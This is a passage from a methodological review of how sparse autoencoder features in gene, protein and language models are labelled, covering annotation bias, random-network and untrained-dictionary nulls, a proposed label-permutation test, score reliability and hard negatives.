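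One feature in the atlas has TGFB1 among its top genes, a label about TGF-beta signalling, and significant matches in all five databases. The label may well be right, but TGFB1 is so heavily annotated that it could help many unrelated terms reach significance too. Another feature is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although nothing suggests that the leukaemia cells were infected. Its top genes presumably overlap with a pathway that, like the TNF pathway, is named after the setting in which researchers studied it.

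### Do the labels predict what happens when a gene is turned down?

The atlas also includes a test against data from an earlier laboratory experiment, in which other researchers used a technique called CRISPRi to turn down individual genes in K562 cells. Kendiukhov took 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, and ran 20 cells for each through Geneformer. Turning down the gene changed the activity of at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. If a feature represents what a transcription factor controls, its top genes should include many of the factor's known targets. The responding features met this standard for only 3 of the 48 factors.

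To check whether the autoencoder had seen too narrow a range of cells, Kendiukhov retrained it on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number rose to 5 of 48 factors, but the five included none of the original three. A test with a 5 per cent error rate would flag two or three of 48 factors by chance, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. This may be right, but the test could easily have missed regulatory links the models had learned. On average only 2.5 features responded to each gene, each feature was represented by 20 genes, and TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links. Such databases also cover genes unevenly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of recorded links per gene can dominate this kind of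 benchmark. Still, given this result, a pathway label is evidence only that a feature's top genes appear together in a database, not that the model has learned how the pathway works.

Another experiment was more favourable. Kendiukhov switched off 50 richly annotated Geneformer features one at a time and compared the effect on genes that matched the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. Part of this difference is built in, because a feature is labelled from the genes on which it is most active, and switching it off has no direct effect where it is inactive. The same experiment on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but Kendiukhov had to replace the real expression values with a constant, which probably weakened the effect.

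### Labels that must beat an untrained dictionary

Some features in a large dictionary will match concepts by chance. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) notes that a model with more features has more chances to match, so it sorts every model's features into the same number of groups before comparing them. For the same reason, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, excluded motifs with fewer than 20 annotated positions when they searched 40,960 features for the best match.

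Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, measured how often such matches occur without a trained dictionary. RumiFold is a general language model that they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the internal representation of a protein that the model uses to answer. They then compared the features with 562 concepts that apply to positions in a protein and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. In the trained dictionary, 13.7 per cent of features qualified, compared with 1.1 per cent in the untrained one.

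If all the untrained dictionary's labels were accidental, about 8 per cent of the trained dictionary's labels would be too ($1.1/13.7$). The true share could be lower, because the untrained dictionary still receives activations from a trained network, and a random direction in those activations may really track a family of proteins.

An autoencoder trained on RumiFold's input, which comes from a separate protein model called ESM-C, had labels for 21.3 per cent of its features, so RumiFold's 13.7 per cent doesn't measure what it learned. Most labelled features in both cases detect a family or domain. RumiFold had more features for specific sites, with dedicated features for 19 of 69 active-site concepts, compared with 7 for the input. Lu and colleagues attribute this to learning to fold proteins. But RumiFold was also trained to name active sites, so it may have learned some of these features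 from the same kind of annotations that were later used to label them.

### Why a random null doesn't correct for annotation bias

The annotation rates in these three studies are not comparable, because the rules for granting a label differ:

| | Kendiukhov | Simon and Zou | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a label | Enriched term among the top 20 genes | F1 above 0.5 on two sets of proteins | Better than an untrained dictionary on held-out proteins |
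| Null model for the labels | None | Network with shuffled weights | Untrained dictionary on a trained network |
| Features with a label | 52.4% (Geneformer), 31.0% (scGPT) | Up to 2,548 of 10,240 per layer | 13.7% |
| Null features with a label | Not measured | 0 | 1.1% |
| Correction for uneven annotation | None | None | None |

A null model can clearly distinguish a trained network from a random one without correcting for annotation bias. Suppose a network learns 100 features for well-studied functions and 100 for obscure ones, and the database is complete enough to label 80 of the first group but only 10 of the second. A shuffled network gets no labels. The difference of 90 labels is strong evidence that training gave the network biological features. But 89 per cent of the labels concern well-studied functions, even though the network represents both kinds equally, and subtracting the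 null model's count of zero doesn't change that percentage.

Comparing a feature with those of a shuffled network also doesn't reveal wrong labels. Suppose training produces a feature for a group of genes that are active together, and several of them are heavily annotated. The enrichment test may return a dozen terms that have little to do with why the genes are active together. A shuffled network would probably not group these genes, so the feature would pass the comparison even though its labels were wrong. To detect this error, researchers would have to keep the feature and randomise the annotations while keeping the number per gene the same.

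Hou and colleagues found a protein feature that matched 17 different functional motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. The feature was active in 96 per cent of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39 per cent of randomly chosen proteins. It evidently responds to something common to many chain ends, so a researcher who saw only one of the 17 matches would give it far too specific a label. Comparison with a random network would be unlikely to reveal this mistake, because the feature does prefer certain chain ends.

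RumiFold's rule does correct for concepts so common or so easy to detect that random directions match them. The untrained dictionary will match them too, which raises the threshold for those concepts. But the rule can't supply missing annotations. Lu and colleagues count a position or protein without an annotation as a negative example, and they note that their scores are therefore lower bounds.

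### What are the unannotated features?

Depending on the layer, between 41 and 55 per cent of Geneformer's features in the atlas have no annotation. They could be noise, or they could represent biology that the databases don't cover. Kendiukhov looked for evidence using guilt by association, a method biologists apply to unstudied genes. Features that are often active together are grouped into modules. In the four layers examined, 95 to 98.5 per cent of the unannotated features were in a module that also contained annotated ones.

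Kendiukhov concludes from this only that most unannotated features are not random noise. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which contain nearly all the features, so sharing a module with an annotated feature may be almost unavoidable. Features may also be active together for statistical rather than biological reasons, and no perturbation experiment checked the result.

Module membership does not support even that claim. In layer 11, the eight modules contain 99.3 per cent of all features, so a feature assigned at random would almost always be grouped with annotated ones. Of the unannotated features, 98.5 per cent were grouped this way, which is no better than random assignment. Across the four layers, 274 features belonged to no module, and 236 of them were unannotated. If module membership indicated biological meaning, unannotated features would have slightly less of it than annotated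 ones.

Kendiukhov's *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) provides better evidence. An earlier study had traced the effects of only 30 features per layer, chosen because they were well annotated. Kendiukhov switched off each of 4,065 features in layer 5 and counted how many features in three later layers changed. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 were unannotated. About 9 would be expected by chance, since 46 per cent of all the features were unannotated, although the paper calls the result striking. Annotation is therefore a poor predictor of a feature's influence, and a study that traces only annotated features will miss a large share of the influential ones. However, the effects measured were on other autoencoder features, so they don't establish that the unannotated features have a biological meaning.

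Experts can't label all of the features either. Claye and colleagues showed an immunologist features and neurons without revealing which were which, and separately ran an enrichment test. Nearly half of the features could not be interpreted by either method. The researchers suggest that gaps in biological knowledge may be one reason, and warn that enrichment tests limit labels to what is already known.

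A language model can easily describe the features that databases leave unlabelled. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and GPT-5 agents wrote detailed descriptions of all of them. Lu and colleagues' autoencoder for ESM-C had the same number of features, and their rule labelled 21.3 per cent of them. The two autoencoders were trained on different layers, and a description can be correct even where a database has no entry. But when every feature has a description, having one is no longer evidence that a feature is meaningful.

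Another option is to use labels that don't depend on how much anyone has studied a protein's function. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses protein geometry, which researchers can calculate for any protein with a known or predicted structure.

Laboratory measurements can also test a feature that has no label. Hou and colleagues used other researchers' measurements of the effects of mutating proteins one position at a time. They selected 1,404 features that helped to predict the stability of one set of protein domains, then tested them on domains with less than 30 per cent sequence identity to that set. The median correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the original protein model. This supports the features as a group, whether or not a database has names for them, but doesn't show what any single feature represents.

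None of this involved a new experiment on an unannotated feature. Hou and colleagues evaluated their more stable protein designs only by computer. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* proposes uncharacterised amino acids that may stabilise small antibodies, but describes them as candidates. Simon and Zou used one of their features to suggest binding sites missing from Swiss-Prot, and say these still need validation.

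## How would a permutation test for feature labels work?

Researchers can give each feature a label written for a different one, without changing the network or its features, and measure how far the scores fall. If the wrong labels score nearly as well, the original score was weak evidence for the original label. Comparing the network with one that has random weights can show that training produced a feature, but not that the feature's label is right.

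*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such tests. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and these often beat guessing by enough to remain significant after that correction. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, building an explicit alternative that the explanation ought to beat, and running the same analysis on both. Interpretability researchers are well placed to do this because they have full access to the network and can build whatever alternative they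 need.

### The procedure

The test requires a label for every feature and a test set of passages that the labeller has not seen. It then goes as follows:

1. Score each label on its own feature's test set.
2. Choose the pool of other features whose labels may stand in for it.
3. Draw $B$ labels at random from the pool and score each of them on the same test set.
4. Count the shuffled labels that score at least as high as the feature's own label, and calculate $p$.
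5. Repeat this for every feature and correct the results for the number of features.

The formula for step 4 is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high}}{B+1}$$

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the feature's own label as one of the candidates. If that label is no better than the labels in the pool, it has the same $1/(B+1)$ chance as each of them of scoring highest. Without the added ones, a label that scored higher than every label in the pool would get $p = 0$, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

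Here is a small example with invented scores:

| Label | Test set of feature 4127 | Test set of a side-effects feature | Test set of a football feature | Test set of a French feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medical dosage instructions" | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| "Side effects of medicines" | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| "Football results" | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| "Text in French" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

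The procedure compares the scores in a column. This guards against test sets that are easy to pass without the label, such as the fuzzing tests that Chen's mark-counting rule could solve, because an easy test set raises every score in the column equally. It doesn't guard against vague labels, since "informative text" might beat three labels about unrelated topics on almost any test set. Researchers can catch vague labels by also comparing the scores in a row, to see whether the label does better on its own feature than on others. The same formula then gives a second $p$.

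### How many shuffles does a dictionary need?

With 199 shuffles, $p$ can't be lower than $1/200 = 0.005$. That is low enough for testing a single feature, but if all the labels in a dictionary of 20,000 features were arbitrary, about 100 would reach it by chance.

The standard correction for a false discovery rate of 5 per cent takes this into account. It accepts a $p$ of 0.005 only if the number of features $r$ that do at least this well satisfies

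$$0.005 \le \frac{r}{20{,}000} \times 0.05$$

which means that $r$ must be at least 2,000. Suppose that 1,500 labels are good enough to beat all 199 rivals and the other 18,500 are arbitrary. About 92 of the arbitrary ones would also beat all their rivals, for a total of roughly 1,592, and the correction would accept none of them.

More shuffles can lower $p$, but only to 0.00005, because the dictionary has only 19,999 other labels. At least 20 features would have to reach this value for any of them to pass the standard correction. None could pass the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and so requires 0.0000025. Restricting the pool to similar features raises the minimum $p$. If only 30 features resemble feature 4127 closely enough to qualify, its $p$ can't be lower than $1/31$, or about 0.03.

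*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 shuffles are enough for a $p$ below 0.05 and that many null models take little compute. This is true when testing a single claim, such as the claim that one layer of a network encodes sentiment, but a labelled dictionary contains a separate claim for every feature. Testing 20,000 features with 199 shuffles takes 4 million scores instead of 20,000. Scoring 540 labels cost 45 dollars in the study of language-specific concepts described earlier, and at that rate 4 million scores would cost about 330,000 dollars.

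Testing a random sample of features is much cheaper. Scoring every label on every test set for 200 features takes 40,000 scores, or about 3,300 dollars at the same rate. Researchers can then reuse those scores to shuffle the labels among the features as many times as they like, and check whether the original assignment has a higher mean score than the shuffled ones. This is a single test of the labeller as a whole, so it needs no correction for the number of features. A labeller could pass by getting only the broad topics right, so the size of the difference is more informative than the pass itself.

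### The choice of shuffle

In the invented example, feature 4127's own label scores 0.88. Suppose labels drawn at random from the whole dictionary average 0.55 on its test set. The difference of 0.33 is weaker evidence for "medical dosage instructions" than it looks, because most of the random labels are about something other than medicine and so had little chance of picking out passages from medicine leaflets.

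Now suppose the labels come only from features with the same topic, a similar firing rate (the share of tokens on which a feature is active) and a similar token entropy, and they score 0.80 on average. The label-specific part of the score is then 0.08 rather than 0.33. The other 0.25 comes from naming the right subject and the right kind of feature.

| Labels drawn from | What the label has to beat | Average shuffled score (invented) | Difference from 0.88 |
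|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature | Mostly labels about unrelated things | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Features matched on topic, firing rate and token entropy | Labels about the same subject and of similar breadth | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Topic matters most, but the other two conditions are also useful. A label like "the word 'record'" fails on nearly every other feature's test set, so single-token features would look very specific in an unmatched shuffle. Features that are often active tend to have labels that describe common things, and a scorer given such a label will probably predict activity more often.

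The probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Probes trained to detect the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the input words and survived the random layers, so beating guessing did not show that the information came from training.

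A shuffle is also uninformative if it changes only things the score doesn't depend on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder of a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, so that every feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when features are active. The score on a test that uses the directions to edit facts in the model fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

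Too much matching can make an accurate label fail the permutation test, which measures whether a label is specific to its feature. The experts' label "plural nouns" covered 101 of the 722 features that McCann examined. Shuffling the labels among those features would give any "plural nouns" feature the same label in about 14 per cent of draws, so its $p$ would stay near 0.14 however accurate the label was. When several labels do equally well, researchers could report the whole group instead of picking one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for explanations in general, since the data often fit several incompatible ones equally well.

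If researchers match topics by grouping features according to the wording of their labels, a wrong label determines which labels it is tested against. Feature 4127's label would be compared only with medical labels, and a label like "speed limits", from a feature that really is related, would be left out. Grouping features by the documents in which they are active would avoid this.

A small difference also doesn't prove that a label is poor. In the earlier "habeas corpus" example, the correct label was far more precise than "legal text" but scored only slightly higher. A specific part of 0.08 could therefore mean that the label is vague, or that the silent passages in the test set are too easy to distinguish from the active ones.

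### One label for every feature

A popularity baseline would apply one generic label to every feature, much as Gillis and Pavlidis used a single ranking of genes for every function. Researchers would try a few hundred candidate labels, such as "formal writing" or "important nouns", on one set of features, choose the one with the best average score, and apply it unchanged to a different set.

On a detection test with random silent passages, this baseline would probably score close to 0.5. It could do better at fuzzing, where a label like "the most informative word in the sentence" might often favour the correct marks. It could also do well on a dictionary whose features mostly concern one subject, such as computer code. Chen's mark-counting rule is a similar baseline because it applied one rule to all features, and it outscored the language models that read the labels.

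For features with labels from a biological database, the baseline could be a fixed list of the terms that appear most often in enrichment results. If ten such terms matched a third of all features, a labeller that matched half of all features would improve on the baseline by only a sixth of the features.

A full table of scores makes it possible to remove popularity from each label's score. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of label $i$ on the test set of feature $j$. The specific part of label $i$'s own score is then

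$$d_i = s_{ii} - \bar{s}_{i\cdot} - \bar{s}_{\cdot i} + \bar{s}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{i\cdot}$ is the label's average score over all test sets, which is high for a label that fits everything. The term $\bar{s}_{\cdot i}$ is the average score of all labels on the feature's test set, which is high if the test is easy, and $\bar{s}_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the average of the whole table. In the four-by-four table above, this gives 0.17 for "medical dosage instructions" and 0.36 for "text in French", whose original scores were much closer, at 0.88 and 0.97. The result still depends on which features are in the table, so matching matters here too.

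### A labeller tested on random gene sets

Genomics has an example of a labeller tested against null inputs. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked five language models, all now outdated, to name the shared function of a set of genes and rate their confidence from 0 to 1. A model with zero confidence was supposed to answer "system of unrelated proteins" instead of proposing a name. Some sets contained the genes of a Gene Ontology term, some were half genes from a term and half random genes, and some were entirely random.

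GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87 per cent of the random sets, and medium or high confidence to 96 per cent of the real ones. The other models were more often confident about random sets, and Llama 2 was not significantly less confident about them than about real ones. Checking only a model's names for real sets would miss this weakness, because GPT-3.5's names were about as close to the curated ones as GPT-4's, but it was much worse at recognising sets whose members had nothing in common.

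The researchers ran an ordinary enrichment test on the same sets, and it found at least one significant term for 27 per cent of the random ones. With a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, a well-calibrated test should do this for no more than about 5 per cent of random sets. An unsuitable background list is one possible reason for the excess.

Hu and colleagues used a form of label shuffling to judge the names. They measured how similar in meaning GPT-4's name was to the curated one, then compared that score with the similarity between GPT-4's name and each of the 11,943 names in the relevant part of the Gene Ontology. The curated name ranked above the 95th percentile in 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. In another 13 per cent, GPT-4's name matched a broader concept. The researchers counted GPT-4's name as similar to the curated one in both groups, which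 total 73 per cent of cases.

This shuffle is unmatched, because the 11,943 names cover all of biology. GPT-4 called one set "DNA damage response and repair", and its curated name was "response to X-ray". That counts as a close match because the curated name ranked above 99 per cent of the names, but about 119 others could still have fitted as well or better. A comparison with terms for other kinds of DNA damage would be much harder to pass.

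Using Gene Ontology names as the standard also limits what the test can detect. One set contained three genes annotated with a process in dendritic cells, and GPT-4 named it after the homing of lymphocytes, another kind of immune cell. The test counts this as a mismatch, although the genes are essential to lymphocyte homing too. And because GPT-4 was trained on the biomedical literature, and possibly on the Gene Ontology database itself, recovering known names doesn't show that it could name a function nobody has described.

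The random genes came from all genes with annotations. A model can easily decline to name a shared function for a set of obscure genes, because it has little information about them. Declining would be harder for a random set of famous genes like TNF and TGFB1, because the model could find some function that most of them share. A stricter test would match the random genes to the real ones by number of annotations.

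The researchers then tested both methods on 300 gene clusters from experiments. GPT-4 named 135 of them and the enrichment test named 229. The researchers compared each named cluster with all the genes associated with its name. The overlap (genes in both groups as a percentage of all genes in either) was at least 10 per cent for only 42 of GPT-4's names and 33 of the enrichment test's. Most names therefore fitted few of the cluster's genes or applied to many genes outside it.

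The same null inputs would work for features. Researchers could give a labeller twenty excerpts that each activate a different feature, or ten from one feature and ten from others, and count how often the labeller offers a confident label. This requires no scorer, so it would be one of the easiest controls to run.

### How noisy are the scores?

A specific part of 0.08 means little if a feature's score moves by that much whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which compares the lasting differences between features with the variation in each feature's own score:

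$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time. A value near 0 means the differences between features are almost entirely noise, and estimates can be slightly negative. The table shows the results of drawing new examples five times, and writing and scoring a new label each time. Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B are the two language models.

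| Scoring method | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Lowest and highest mean, Pythia | Lowest and highest mean, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.611 to 0.629 | 0.599 to 0.604 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.520 to 0.526 |
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.124 to 0.522 | −0.128 to 0.459 |

For detection and fuzzing, the mean hardly changed although the scores of individual features were mostly noise. Averaging explains this. If each feature's score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the error in the mean of $n$ features has a standard deviation of

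$$\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The detection figures for Pythia imply a $\sigma_e$ of about 0.05. The error in the mean over the 239 features in that experiment is about 0.003. A team could therefore report a dictionary's average score to two decimal places without being able to tell which of its features have good labels.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all features together, which is presumably why the simulation means varied so widely. One feature active on algebra got nearly the same label in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but this could hide small differences, because each detection test had at most ten active passages and ten silent ones, so scores typically move in steps of about 0.05. Such coarse scores also produce many ties in a permutation test, and every tie counts against the feature's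 own label.

Chanin's audit seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because it finds that auto-interpretability scores are steady enough to compare most dictionaries after a single run. Chanin scored one Gemma dictionary five times with different random seeds, using 1,000 features each time. The mean was 0.839, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For two dictionaries scored once each, the smallest reliable difference is

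$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s \approx 0.016$$

where $t_{0.025,\,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. With the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. If the errors are independent, this implies an error of about $0.002 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.06$ for a single feature, close to the 0.05 above. The two audits therefore agree about individual features. They differ mainly because Chanin looked at averages and changed only the random seed, while van der Ben and colleagues also changed the texts, the labeller and the wording. Across their two models and four scoring methods, the autoencoder's design accounted for at most 15 per cent of the variance, and usually for 3 per cent or less.

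A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other benchmarks on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect dictionary made of the true features. One benchmark, meant to measure how well features can remove a spurious correlation, scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the autoencoders. The auto-interpretability score couldn't be tested this way because artificial activations come with no text for a labeller to read. It also couldn't reliably distinguish four variants of one autoencoder design, because retraining the same variant changed the score too much.

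If each score has an error of 0.05, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a specific part of 0.08 could easily be noise. If the errors are independent, averaging over 20 matched labels and four fresh test sets would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.026, and 0.08 would then be about three standard deviations from zero.

### Which steps have researchers run?

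Researchers have used several parts of this procedure on language-model features. They have used the other parts only on different problems, so applying those parts to feature labels is a proposal.

| Step | Labels of language-model features | Related use |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on fresh passages | Standard practice | |
| Repeating the scoring | van der Ben and colleagues, Chanin | |
| Networks with random weights | Heap and colleagues | Probes, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
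| One rule for every feature | Chen's mark count | Gillis and Pavlidis, for gene functions |
| Shuffled labels with a $p$ for each feature | Proposal | Hu and colleagues' ranking of gene-set names |
| Matched shuffles | Proposal | Glass and Girvan, for gene lists |
| Meaningless inputs for the labeller | Proposal | Hu and colleagues, for gene sets |

Oikarinen and colleagues did something close to a label shuffle when they scored both correct and incorrect labels on neurons with known functions, but they did it to compare metrics rather than to test the labels.

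A small first study could score each of 200 features with its own label and 20 matched labels on four test sets. That takes 16,800 scores, or about 1,400 dollars at the earlier rate. The study should include some of the rule-based artificial features proposed earlier, because their correct labels are known. If those labels don't score higher than the matched ones, the test sets or the matching are at fault, and the results for the real features can't be trusted either.

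## Do held-out annotations, harder negatives and interventions break the circle?

A permutation test compares labels only on the passages in the test set. If none of them distinguishes "medical dosage instructions" from "upper limits on quantities", both labels get the same score, and more shuffling will not show which is right. Other controls use different evidence, such as fresh text, though testing a label this way is still close to the labelling procedure. Annotations from people who never saw the features, and experiments that change the network's activity and observe the output, are more independent of that procedure.

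### Held-out data

Most studies test a label on new examples from the same body of text. This only avoids reusing the examples the label was written from. The new examples are still selected by the same rule, and the labeller and scorer still rely on the same concepts.

How examples are selected matters even within one body of text. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's examples into tenths by activation strength, then ran a version of their intruder test in which all five excerpts activated the same feature, with four from one tenth and the intruder from another. If features responded to the same thing at every strength, Llama 3.1 70B should have scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. It scored 51 per cent when the intruder was one of the weakest examples among four of the strongest, so new examples that activate a feature strongly are poor evidence about what activates it weakly.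 It scored only about 13 per cent when the intruder was a strong example among weak ones, perhaps because the weak examples had too little in common for the strong one to stand out.

Testing on a different corpus also removes patterns specific to one collection, such as questions about songs that gave a BERT neuron a misleading label. Van der Ben and colleagues used four corpora but evaluated only features that were active in all four. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the features whose labels are probably least likely to carry over.

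A stricter split withholds whole families of examples from the labeller. Suppose researchers collect 200 excerpts that activate feature 4127, covering the full range of activation strengths: 100 from medicine leaflets, 40 about speed limits, 30 about loans and 30 about luggage allowances. A random split sends half of each group to the labeller and half to the scorer. A split by family sends all the leaflets and speed limits to the labeller and keeps the loans and luggage for the scorer. The table compares three possible labels, assuming that each label matches every excerpt on the topics it names and no passage that leaves the feature inactive.

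| Label | Active passages found, random split | Balanced accuracy | Active passages found, split by family | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medical dosage instructions" | 50 of 100 | 0.75 | 0 of 60 | 0.50 |
| "Medicine doses and speed limits" | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0 of 60 | 0.50 |
| "Upper limits on quantities" | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 60 of 60 | 1.00 |

A label that merely lists topics the labeller saw can score 0.85 with the random split, but it falls to chance level with the split by family. The labeller needs at least two families for a fair chance of finding the general rule, and researchers should rotate which families they hold out. They should define families by source, such as website or type of document, because grouping by meaning would bring back their own idea of what the feature is about. Even then, the split doesn't help with a concept that neither the labeller nor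 the scorer knows.

Annotations from people who never saw the features are stronger evidence, because the features can't have influenced them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used texts already sorted by sentiment, topic or emotion. A classifier using 20 GPT-2 features, chosen on training texts, sorted 75 per cent of the test texts correctly on average, compared with 48 per cent for 20 random features and 80 per cent for the full activations. The chosen features clearly carry information that the annotators recorded, which is evidence for the dictionary. It isn't evidence for any feature's label, because the classifier doesn't use the labels. To test a label such as "positive reviews", researchers would have to pick the feature with that label before looking at the annotations, then measure how well that feature alone matches them.

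Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) also built the test set for *CE-Bench* without looking at any features. They picked 1,000 subjects from WikiData, a public database, and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of contrasting stories about each. A dictionary scores well if some feature responds very differently to the two stories in a pair, and if some feature responds differently to the subject than to the average subject.

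Part of the circle still remains. Gulko and colleagues kept only subjects familiar to an average English speaker, so a dictionary gets no credit for features about obscure ones. They also validated their score against SAEBench's auto-interpretability scores, which come from a language model, and treated those as the correct answer. Across 48 autoencoders, the rank correlation was 0.55. It rose to 0.71 when they added a term for sparsity and chose its weight to maximise agreement.

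Researchers could also test labels against annotations made later, as in genomics, but for language-model features someone would have to annotate new text after the labels were final.

### Harder negatives

Independent test data can still be too easy. When the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random, the label "legal text" scores nearly as well as "habeas corpus", and the choice between them depends on the labeller's habits. Hard negatives are inactive passages that resemble the active ones closely enough to separate such labels, which leaves less room for shared prior knowledge to affect the result.

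To expose labels that are too broad, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found harder negatives by searching for similar text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead used passages on which a feature was inactive but another feature in the dictionary with a similar direction was active. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, labelled 100 random features from each network, and each scored the other's labels. The table gives the AUROC.

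| Network | Qwen's labels, random negatives | Qwen's labels, hard negatives | Mistral's labels, random negatives | Mistral's labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
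| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The hard negatives removed about 40 per cent of the margin above chance for Qwen's labels and 30 per cent for Mistral's. With random negatives, Qwen's labels score 0.08 higher on Gemma-2-9B than on GPT-2, but with hard negatives the two are level. This doesn't prove that the two networks' features are equally easy to label, because neighbouring features may be closer together in one dictionary than in the other. Flaws in the labels also don't explain the whole drop, since a scorer will make more mistakes on difficult passages even with a perfect label.

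McCann proposes a score built entirely from such comparisons. For feature $f$, researchers find the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts. For each neighbour $g$, they draw pairs of texts, where $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The scorer reads the label of $f$ and gives each text a probability $J$ of activating it. The score is

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

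A label such as "plural nouns" that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour, the test takes 64 judgements. McCann estimates that this is about 32 times the work of a detection score, but Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature for their detection scores, so the real difference may be small. McCann did not try the test on any features.

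Hard negatives catch labels that are too broad, but a label like "medical dosage instructions" is too narrow. The purity score in FADE addresses this error. For this score, the researchers take the same ratings of passages that they used for responsiveness and rank the passages by the feature's activity. If $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall of the passages above the $j$-th threshold, purity is

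$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

The score falls when a feature is strongly active on passages without the concept. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.60 for the dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.56 for the one of about 65,000.

Puri and colleagues discard passages that only partly express the concept. This makes the ratings more consistent, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with GPT-4o on only 45 per cent of those passages, compared with 93 per cent of the passages without the concept. But it also removes the borderline cases, where a slightly wrong label would be easiest to notice.

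Researchers can also create hard negatives by editing text. Some features seem to track reasoning because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but they may be responding to words common in those solutions, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active.

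For some of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It also reworded real solutions so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. No feature passed all the tests. The reworded solutions are stronger evidence against a label like "logical reasoning" than the word-insertion results are. The researchers counted the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result easier to get, and a true reasoning feature might reasonably respond to "therefore".

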